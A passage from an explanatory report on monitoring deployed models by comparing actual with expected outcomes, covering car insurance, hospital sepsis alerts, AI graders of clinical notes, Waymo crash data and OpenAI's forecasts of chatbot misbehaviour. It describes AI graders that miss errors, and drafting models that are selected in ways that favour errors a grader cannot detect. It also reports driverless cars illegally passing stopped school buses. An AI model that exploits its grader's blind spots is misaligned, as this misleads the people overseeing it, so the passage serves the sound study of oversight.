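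| Over-30s, +15% at age 60 | 0.20 | not reported | not reported |
| Over-30s, +25% at age 60 | 0.021 | not reported | not reported |
| Over-30s, +40% at age 60 | 0.016 | not reported | not reported |

The figures are p-values, so small ones are evidence of drift. The pattern of p-values indicates what to repair. After the uniform increase, the ranking and local calibration were still sound, so the insurer could keep the model and adjust its overall level. Worse ranking or local miscalibration would call for a new model.

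The age scenarios are weaker evidence that the ranking test detects changes a total would miss. All the changes were increases, so total claims rose too. Even in the mildest case, a 45-year-old's claim rate rose by 10%, as much as in the uniform scenario. The expected A/E ratio in that uniform scenario would be about 110%, more than five standard deviations from 100%. If most drivers were around 45, a simple total would have revealed the change, while the ranking test gave an unremarkable 0.20. A harder scenario for the total would have lowered some drivers' claim rates to keep total claims constant.

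### Where to set the alarm

Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, which limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. Brauer and colleagues argue that this threshold is poorly suited to monitoring, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, while a missed change leaves a faulty model setting prices. In 1,000 simulations of each scenario, they found that testing at the 5% level missed real drift too often. They suggest that 0.32 may be more appropriate, which means reacting when the Gini score moves by more than one standard deviation. They do not recommend a fixed level, because the costs of the two errors differ between businesses.

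Assuming a normal distribution, if drift lowers the expected Gini score by two standard deviations, a test at the 5% level detects it about 52% of the time and a test at 0.32 about 84%. For a drop of one standard deviation, the figures are 17% and 50%. But a sound model fails the more sensitive test in about one review out of three. If an insurer ran independent ranking, global and local tests at 0.32 each, at least one would give a false alarm in 69% of reviews. A threshold this sensitive makes sense only if investigating an alarm takes few resources. Frequent testing also increases false alarms. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten looks at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%.

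Changes in record-keeping can also look like drift. Brauer and colleagues split their policy records so that each claim had its own one-day row, a common step in data processing. The model's coefficients stayed the same, but the deviance loss nearly tripled, from 42.0 to 120.6, and the Gini score fell by 0.012, about one standard deviation. They recommend combining each policyholder's rows before testing. The ranking test also requires old and new data with a similar mix of policies, so the actuary has to check that first.

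Exposure needs similar care, because it can depend on the outcome. Wüthrich notes that drivers often end a policy after an accident because they replace the car. Suppose one driver has no claims in a full year and another has one claim and leaves after a tenth of a year. Averaging their rates gives (0 + 10) ÷ 2, or five claims a year, but dividing total claims by total exposure gives 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.9. An AI developer could make the same mistake by averaging error rates across conversations, if users tend to leave soon after a bad answer.

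### What the profession advises

The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) is educational material and isn't binding. It encourages actuaries to monitor in real time for data drift, such as a sudden increase in one age group, and concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. It also recommends automatic alerts, comparisons of outputs with expected outcomes, and a log of what changed in each version of a model and why.

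The paper suggests alerts when performance deviates "significantly" but leaves the actuary to decide how large a deviation and how many events that requires. It proposes a retraining protocol that could run annually or less often, depending on the model's risk, new data and changes in regulation. This is closer to the fixed schedule that Brauer and colleagues criticise than to their tests. The International Actuarial Association advises that models such as ChatGPT may be unsuitable for actuarial work where nobody can meaningfully understand or validate the reasons for an output.

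### Why car insurance is an easy case

The outcome in car insurance is a single number, and policyholders have a financial reason to report it. The same nine fields describe every policy, so the insurer knows the inputs and can recalculate expected claims whenever the mix of policies changes. The model predicts the same kind of claim every year. It stays fixed between updates, so all the claims in a period test the same set of predictions. The price has little effect on whether a driver crashes, whereas a hospital's risk alert is meant to change what happens to the patient.

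A general-purpose chatbot meets none of the first four conditions. Even recalculating its expected failures for a new mix of users is hard, because their requests don't fit into nine fields.

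## Hospital risk alerts and outcomes changed by treatment

When hospital staff act on a risk alert, they may prevent the event it predicted. An A/E ratio calculated afterwards compares the number of events expected without treatment to the number that occurred with treatment.

Sepsis alerts are a good example of the problem. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

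### Epic's sepsis model, then and now

Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

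The researchers measured the AUROC of Epic's model, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have missed 82%. Only 843 (12%) of the 6,971 flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

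Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the difference from Michigan's result came from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found a similarly low AUROC of 0.65.

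Epic released a second version in 2022, based on boosted decision trees that each hospital can tune to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The researchers set each version's alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

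| | Version 1, 2021 study | Version 1, 2026 study | Version 2, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital can't use another's threshold. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

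### A correct forecast with an A/E ratio of 50%

Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, each with a 20% risk of septic shock if doctors do nothing, so the expected number of events is 200. Doctors treat them all, and treatment prevents half of the events, leaving 100. The A/E ratio is 50%, with a Poisson interval of about 41% to 61%, even though the forecast of untreated risk was exactly right. Collecting more data would narrow the interval around 50% but would not remove the effect of treatment from the ratio.

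The hospital would see the same 50% ratio if treatment did nothing and the model had predicted twice the true risk. A ratio of 100% isn't reassuring either, because it would result if the forecast was correct and treatment did nothing, or if the untreated risk had doubled to 40% and treatment then halved it.

An insurer that found a stable actual-to-expected ratio of 50% would halve its expected rate. If the hospital halves its predicted risks in the same way, and its alerts go off at 15%, patients with a true risk of 20% without treatment will score 10% and get no alert. The table covers 1,000 such patients each year, on the assumption that doctors treat only after an alert.

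| Year | Predicted risk | Alert and treatment | Expected events | Actual events | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 2, after halving the forecast | 10% | No | 100 | 200 | 200% |
| 3, after doubling it again | 20% | Yes | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The recalibration causes 100 extra cases of septic shock in the second year. In practice, doctors would notice some of these patients without an alert, so the harm would be smaller. But unlike a pension fund's new mortality table, a hospital's new risk forecasts may change who gets treated.

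Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treatment affects the measured accuracy of a published hospital model. They changed the records as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of the bad outcomes. Measured accuracy fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions stayed the same. In further simulations, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% too low.

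### Estimating the risk without treatment

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from some patients at random and compare their outcomes with the forecast. If the hospital withholds 100 of the 1,000 alerts, it expects 20 cases of shock in that group, ten of which treatment would have prevented. Even if exactly 20 occur, the interval for the A/E ratio runs from about 61% to 154%, too wide to rule out a 50% rise in risk. If the hospital withholds 500 alerts and the expected 100 cases occur, the interval narrows to about 81% to 122%, but treatment would have prevented 50 of those cases.

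MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio, ran such an experiment with Epic's alerts in its emergency department. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reported that staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the hospital silenced them for another 313. Case Western Reserve University reported that patients whose alerts were visible spent more days alive and out of hospital than those under standard care. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the results were good enough for MetroHealth to end the trial early and turn on the alerts for everyone. A monitoring programme needs new outcomes unaffected by the alerts every year, and MetroHealth could no longer collect them. Wong and colleagues also couldn't test both versions silently, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

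The ethical objection is weaker when nobody knows whether an alert helps, which is common. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported that, before clearance, developers had tested only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for their effect on patients' health. A hospital group can also switch on a new alert at one site after another in random order, so that no site loses an alert it already has. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a trial that introduced septic-shock alerts this way and found early treatment in 39.0% of one group and 38.9% of the other. Withholding those alerts would have done patients very little harm. This kind of staggered rollout works only while the alert is new.

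**Causal modelling** avoids withholding anything. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many events treatment prevented and add them back. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients are among 10,000 in the hospital, and that nobody received the treatment before the alerts began. Treatment lowers the risk of the flagged tenth by 10 percentage points, so the model lowers the hospital's overall event rate by 1 point. Their correction is

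untreated risk of flagged patients = observed risk + (reduction in overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

which gives 10% + (1% ÷ 10%) = 20%, the original forecast.

The result depends heavily on the estimated effect of treatment. If analysts believe treatment prevents a third of events instead of half, they will infer 150 untreated events and a corrected ratio of 75%. If they believe it prevents two-thirds, they will infer 300 events and a ratio of 150%. They would have to estimate the effect from records in which doctors treated the patients who looked sickest, and this selection can make a good treatment look harmful. Analysts can adjust for the differences in the records, but they cannot verify that the records contain everything that mattered.

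*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) recommends adjusting for each patient's probability of being treated. The adjustment works only if some flagged patients go untreated, and such patients become rarer as doctors come to trust the alerts. Ansari and colleagues' method also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes, and half of Michigan's patients had 93 or more predictions.

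A hospital could instead monitor only the patients without alerts. If the model affects care only through its alerts, the treatment they prompt doesn't change outcomes in this group, and an ordinary A/E ratio is valid. If the model predicts 100 events among these 9,000 patients and 150 occur, the hospital has good evidence that the forecast for low-risk patients is too low. This comparison would miss a doubling of risk among the flagged patients, who matter most. It is also unreliable if doctors take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe.

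Patients with scores just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, but only those above it trigger an alert. A study in the 2026 review compared these two groups to evaluate an alert for patients whose condition was worsening, and found that the alert reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold. Nobody had to withhold an alert for this comparison, but the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold and may not hold for those at the highest risk.

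### Who gets a diagnosis, and when

A recorded case of sepsis, unlike a death, depends partly on what a doctor ordered. Wong and colleagues counted a case when a patient had worsening organ function and a suspected infection. They defined suspected infection as an order for a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given within a set period around that order. A patient with sepsis whom doctors never tested or treated for infection therefore counts as not having sepsis. If the model also failed to flag that patient, its miss counts as a correct prediction.

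An alert can also create cases. It may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ failure has another cause, and that patient then meets the definition. These false cases make the model look more accurate. Successful prevention has the opposite effect. In the example with 1,000 flagged patients, if alerts prevented 100 true cases and created 100 false ones, the A/E ratio would be 100%.

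Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They suggest the effect was small because recorded sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. Both points are reasonable, but a stable rate could also result from opposite errors that offset each other. During the study, staff saw only version 2's alerts, so any orders that alerts prompted would have favoured version 2 in the comparison. This could explain some of its advantage over version 1, but probably not all of it, because the gap was so large.

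The study also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score in that situation. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70) instead of 60%.

Even a reliable diagnosis may come late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 review, suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The hospital gets a result 25 days sooner but may miss a change that affects only later deaths.

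### Monitoring as a statistical test

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals check their models too irregularly and notice problems too late. They propose formal tests with known rates of false alarms and missed changes. A hospital would first test whether its patients or their outcomes had changed, and then whether the model's performance had worsened. It could test whether performance had fallen by more than a tolerated amount since launch, or whether it was below a fixed minimum.

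To show how rare monitoring is, they write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, "include a post-deployment surveillance plan". The figure comes from a review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, available as the 2024 preprint *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*. The reviewers read the public summary documents for 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. This finding is narrower than the quoted claim, because a manufacturer may have a plan that its summary omits, or one that doesn't involve a prospective study. The 9% is good evidence that the public can rarely see how a manufacturer will monitor its device, but it doesn't show how many manufacturers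 have a plan.

Dolin and colleagues leave causal analysis to future work, which is a serious gap for alerts. In the septic-shock example, the share of flagged patients who have the event falls from 20% before launch to 10% afterwards. With 1,000 patients, their test would almost certainly detect that fall, and the hospital might conclude that a working model had failed. A low false-alarm rate wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it protects against chance variation and the fall isn't due to chance. Dolin and colleagues also exclude language models, partly because these can give different answers to the same input.

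### When the grader changes

Hospitals increasingly use language models to draft notes of patient visits, and one vendor's system does this for more than a million visits a week. Doctors can't check all the notes, so developers use a second AI model to grade them. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that both systems can change after release. If the measured error rate falls, the notes may have improved or the grader may be missing more errors.

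They recommend keeping a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases and periodically having the grader score them again. Suppose 40 of the notes in this set omit an instruction to seek emergency care. The grader detects 32 of them in January and 20 in March, after an update. The notes and their labels stayed the same, so the change must come from the grader. Over the same period, the share of new notes that it marks as faulty falls from 8% to 5%. If 10% of new notes were faulty throughout, the grader's decline from 80% to 50% detection would explain the entire fall.

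If the grader had still found 32 in March, the hospital would know only that it worked as before on old cases. The drafting model might have begun to make errors that the fixed set doesn't contain. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore pair the re-scoring with clinicians' review of new cases, including a random sample of those the grader passed, because reviewing only flagged cases would not reveal the errors it misses. If five notes in 100 are unsafe, a grader that passes all 100 still agrees with clinicians on 95, so high overall agreement can also hide missed errors.

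Small changes to a grader can greatly change its results. In one audit, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Developers should therefore record the exact model, instructions and settings behind every measured rate, and treat a supplier's update as a new grader.

Using the grader to improve the system creates another feedback problem. If developers keep whichever version of the drafting model scores best, they will tend to favour errors the grader doesn't detect. Omissions are a particular risk, since across eight grader designs, AI models could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Abou Mrad and colleagues want independent clinicians to compare the old and new versions on cases nobody used in development. Their proposals are untested, and 19 of their 66 references are preprints.

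### Which problems chatbots share

Changes in the grader affect chatbots at least as much as hospital software, because developers use models to grade huge numbers of open-ended replies and often update those models. The effect of treatment on outcomes is less of a problem when the event being counted is a fault in the reply itself. An invented legal citation is wrong whatever the user does next, so a developer can count it without knowing the outcome.

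The same feedback occurs when a developer counts harm to users. If a chatbot urges people with chest pain to call an ambulance and most of them recover, its warnings may look excessive. Filters that block dangerous conversations cause the same difficulty, because a blocked conversation leads to no harm that anyone can count. Developers can, however, let the model finish a blocked reply without sending it and then grade the result, whereas a hospital can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Developers still can't observe what the user would have done with the unsent reply.

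Developers can also avoid some of the selection bias in medical diagnoses by grading a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mainly by Google employees, says user complaints are unlikely to be sufficient for monitoring health chatbots. It adds that people change their questions as they gain experience with a model, so the model's earlier answers can shift its mix of uses. Harm outside the conversation is harder for a chatbot developer to track than for a hospital, which has a record of whether its patient developed sepsis. The developer may never learn whether a user with the same symptoms saw a doctor.

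## Driverless cars compared with insured human drivers

Car crashes leave damage, and the police or an insurer often hears about them, so a company that runs driverless cars can learn about most of the harm they do. The developer of a health chatbot usually can't do this. The company can also compare its cars with human drivers, whose crashes American states and insurers have counted for decades. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their mileage. Researchers can use that mileage to calculate an A/E ratio for its cars much as they would for an insurer's customers.

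### Liability claims over 25 million miles

In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted liability claims, in which somebody asks the driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury, as a rough measure of the crashes a driver caused. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the cars had nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected.

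The expected counts come from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of human driving. The researchers used zip codes to match human claim rates to the places where Waymo operates, converted the insurers' vehicle-years into miles, and weighted each city by Waymo's mileage there. The expected count depends as much on the estimate of how far people drive as on the number of claims they make. For example, if 1,000 insured cars in a city have 40 claims in a year and travel 12,500 miles each, their rate is 3.2 claims per million miles, so a fleet that drove 10 million miles there would have 32 expected claims. If the insured cars travelled only 10,000 miles each, the expected number would be 40.

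Swiss Re calculated a second baseline from cars of model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking and similar aids.

| Type of claim | Human baseline | Expected | Actual | A/E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | All insured cars | 78 | 9 | 12% | 5–22% |
| Property damage | 2018–2021 models | 63 | 9 | 14% | 7–27% |
| Bodily injury | All insured cars | 26 | 2 | 8% | 1–28% |
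| Bodily injury | 2018–2021 models | 21 | 2 | 10% | 1–34% |

The intervals are Poisson intervals and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's claim counts. Using a baseline of newer cars lowers the expected claims by about a fifth and barely affects the conclusion. The property-damage interval would reach 100% only if the baseline drivers' claim rate were less than 22% of the average.

The usual credibility formula would give nine claims a weight of only 0.09, so an insurer that followed the formula literally would reduce Waymo's premium by 8%.

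Swiss Re's first study with Waymo, a year or so earlier, had much less data. It covered 3.8 million miles and found no bodily-injury claims. At the later study's human rate, about four claims would have been expected, so by the rule of three Waymo's true rate could still have been as high as three-quarters of the human one.

### Objections to the insurance comparison

Both bodily-injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. The study counted them, which makes Waymo's record look worse than it should if either closes without a payment. Some injured people claim long after a crash, and missing those claims makes the record look better than it should. If late claims eventually doubled both counts, the A/E ratios would be 23% for property damage and 15% for bodily injury.

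The insured drivers also used freeways, while Waymo's driverless cars kept to other roads. This probably biases the comparison against Waymo, because freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, which lowers the expected count. The effect on injury claims is less certain because freeway crashes happen at higher speeds.

Waymo's cars are taxis, but the baseline is private cars. Human taxi drivers would be a closer match, since taxis spend long hours in busy districts, but Waymo says no public data give both crashes and miles for taxis or ride-hailing across a wide range of outcomes. People may also be more willing to claim against a large company than against a private driver. If so, the comparison understates how well Waymo's cars drive.

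The study's ties to Waymo are a more serious concern. One author, Tilia Gode, is the company's head of risk and insurance. Gode told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than fault. Swiss Re supplied the human baseline, which limits what Waymo could have influenced, but the strongest check is a study by people outside both companies.

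### Police-reportable crashes over 50 million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published such a study in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of human drivers in the same cities. Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist for studies of this kind with researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, but neither company produced the IIHS study. It covers 50 million driverless miles, including nearly all the miles in the Swiss Re study, so the two studies count the same fleet's crashes in different ways and are not separate samples.

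Most of the work was deciding which crashes to count. Federal reports on driverless cars covered almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is injured or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and they don't report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues first merged 1,692 reports into 977 incidents, then removed about a quarter because they happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors.

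They counted "maybe" as "yes", which left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The overall human rate weights each city by how much people drive there. Weighting by Waymo's mileage in each city instead, as an actuary would, gives the expected counts below.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Expected | Actual | A/E | 95% interval |
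|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 130.7 | 31 | 24% | 16–34% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38.4 | 25 | 65% | 42–96% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 20.7 | 6 | 29% | 11–63% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 1.9 | 2 | 104% | 13–374% |
| All | 50.0 | 3.84 | 191.8 | 64 | 33% | 26–43% |

The overall reduction is now 67%, so the weighting makes little difference. Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but fewer than two crashes were expected there, which is too few to tell much about how the cars drive in that city.

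The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is harder to interpret. Arizona drivers must report damage above $300, so minor human crashes are more likely to enter the baseline in Phoenix. The San Francisco baseline covers a wide urban area including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggested that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

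The choice of event matters much more than the choice of weights:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | A/E against 191.8 expected |
|---|---|---|
| All in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 194% |
| Definitely or possibly police-reportable | 64 | 33% |
| Definitely police-reportable | 25 | 13% |

Dividing the federal crash count by Waymo's mileage and comparing the result with police data makes the cars appear to crash almost twice as often as human drivers. The 64 crashes are the most defensible choice, though they depend on the researchers' judgement of often vague descriptions. The reports give that judgement some support, since they mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes labelled "yes", 42% of those labelled "maybe" and 16% of those labelled "no".

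Waymo also warns against confusing the rate of crashes with the rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet with an average record look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as other drivers.

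### Why one study found 88% and the other 68%

The main reason is that a liability claim normally counts against the driver who caused the crash, while IIHS counted every crash that involved a Waymo car. The Waymo car was stationary before 28 of the 64 crashes. Even a better driver has limited control over being hit from behind. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

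Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or might have been the main cause of ten of the 64 crashes. If crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average and one driver is mainly to blame in each, human drivers would have caused about 107 of the 192 expected crashes. Ten actual crashes against 107 expected gives an A/E ratio of 9%, close to the 12% and 8% from the insurance claims. The check is rough because the researchers judged fault from the company's own accounts, but it suggests the two studies largely agree.

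An insurer setting a liability premium needs the figure for claims, while a city deciding whether to allow the taxis needs the figure for all crashes, because a passenger can be hurt even when another driver is at fault, such as when the taxi is hit from behind.

### Newer results and the choice of baseline

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Its published figures imply about 183 injury crashes against 1,024 expected, including about three with a serious or fatal injury against 58 expected.

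More than half of those 1,024 expected crashes are in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 in the IIHS data. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for injury crashes that people don't report. If 32% go unreported, the IIHS rate rises to 1.28 ÷ 0.68, or 1.88. The same correction raises the IIHS rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles to 2.00 and 2.57, close to Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is still 3.6 times the corrected IIHS rate. The most likely explanation is that Waymo weights the human rate towards the dense districts where its cars mostly drive, while IIHS averaged over the whole urban area.

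Using 1.88 for San Francisco and Waymo's own rates elsewhere would lower the expected total to about 626 and the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 71%. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable because human drivers crash more often in those districts, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either baseline. But about 11 percentage points of the 82% reduction depend on which streets are used to represent San Francisco.

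Including empty cars somewhat exaggerates the reduction in injuries, because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with people in the car. Waymo responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. This is persuasive, particularly since no grader has to judge whether an airbag inflated.

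Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. With so few expected, only a count of zero or one would put the whole interval for the actual-to-expected ratio below 100%.

All of these baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", because the comparison is with how people actually drive rather than how well they could. In simulations, Waymo has compared its software with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A stricter human baseline would need its own exposure count, as would a comparison of a chatbot with lawyers or doctors at their most careful.

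### Crashes without miles

The federal reports come from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued in 2021 mainly to find defects. The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so the researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo.

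The federal crash data don't include miles driven, so they can't show whether Cruise, the driverless-car company that General Motors owned, had a higher or lower crash rate than human drivers. Its driverless cars had 41 crashes that met the IIHS standard before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. That would be about half the overall human rate if the cars had driven 20 million miles, and double it if they had driven 5 million. Nearly all the crash descriptions in the federal data are at least partly blacked out, but even complete descriptions wouldn't show how far the cars had driven.

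Publishing mileage is voluntary, and a company with a good record has more reason to do it than one with a bad record, so Waymo's results may not be typical of driverless cars. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for mandatory monthly mileage reports by location for every fleet, a single up-to-date record of each crash, and an end to reports with the whole description blacked out.

NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025. The change makes the reported crashes more like those people report to the police, but reported crashes per mile should fall from that month even if the cars drive no better. An analyst would therefore have to apply the new threshold to the old crashes before comparing the two periods.

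### Successive versions of the software

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent miles dominate the total, and that safety researchers often combine even different manufacturers' versions of a technology. More than 80% of the miles do date from after the IIHS study period. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. If the true rate had been the same in both years, about 12 of the 63 crashes would be expected in 2023. There were 16, a difference that chance could easily explain.

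Combining versions is a reasonable way to check whether the fleet has so far crashed less than people, but a poor way to notice that the latest version is worse. Suppose a new release doubles the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and stays in use for four weeks. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's pace early in 2026, the cars would have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11. Over all miles to date, the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. The new release's own crash rate would still be 64% below the human rate.

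The same 21 crashes give an A/E ratio of about 200% against the previous release's rate, with an interval of roughly 120% to 300%. The developer could detect the change within a month if it used the previous version as the baseline. A month would be too short for serious injuries, since at Waymo's average rate a month of driving would produce about 0.2 of them. Waymo relies on tests before release for that purpose and describes the crash statistics as a later check on those tests.

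Some faults never appear in crash statistics. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights went off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software released from 20 August until just before 5 November 2025. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, so Waymo's A/E ratio could have stayed low throughout that period.

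Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025 and said it believed they now handled school buses better than people do. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update had worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, though it has not concluded that the update failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

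Saying that "a majority" of incidents happened after the repair gives a count without exposure. The recalled releases were in use for less than three months, and a growing fleet has driven for much longer since, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if the rate per mile dropped sharply. The regulator would need to know how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after the repair, not just how many miles they drove, because a car that drives at night or in the school holidays meets few school buses. It would also need a limit on how many failures it will tolerate, because a repair that halves the rate of passing stopped school buses may still leave it too high.

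## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4

In March 2026 OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for its chatbot ChatGPT, would misbehave in each of 20 ways. After the release, it measured the same behaviours in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the comparison, which is the closest thing to an experience study of a chatbot. It has defined events, a count of exposure and an expected rate for every category, but no trigger for action. The researchers did not say what forecast would stop a release or how large an error in the forecast would lead them to act.

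### Replaying old conversations

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, but OpenAI had no such baseline for a new chatbot. It had to produce its own, using a five-step method called deployment simulation.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply. All earlier replies in the conversation are still the old model's.
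3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for an AI grader for each behaviour. The share of simulated replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, which gives the actual rate.

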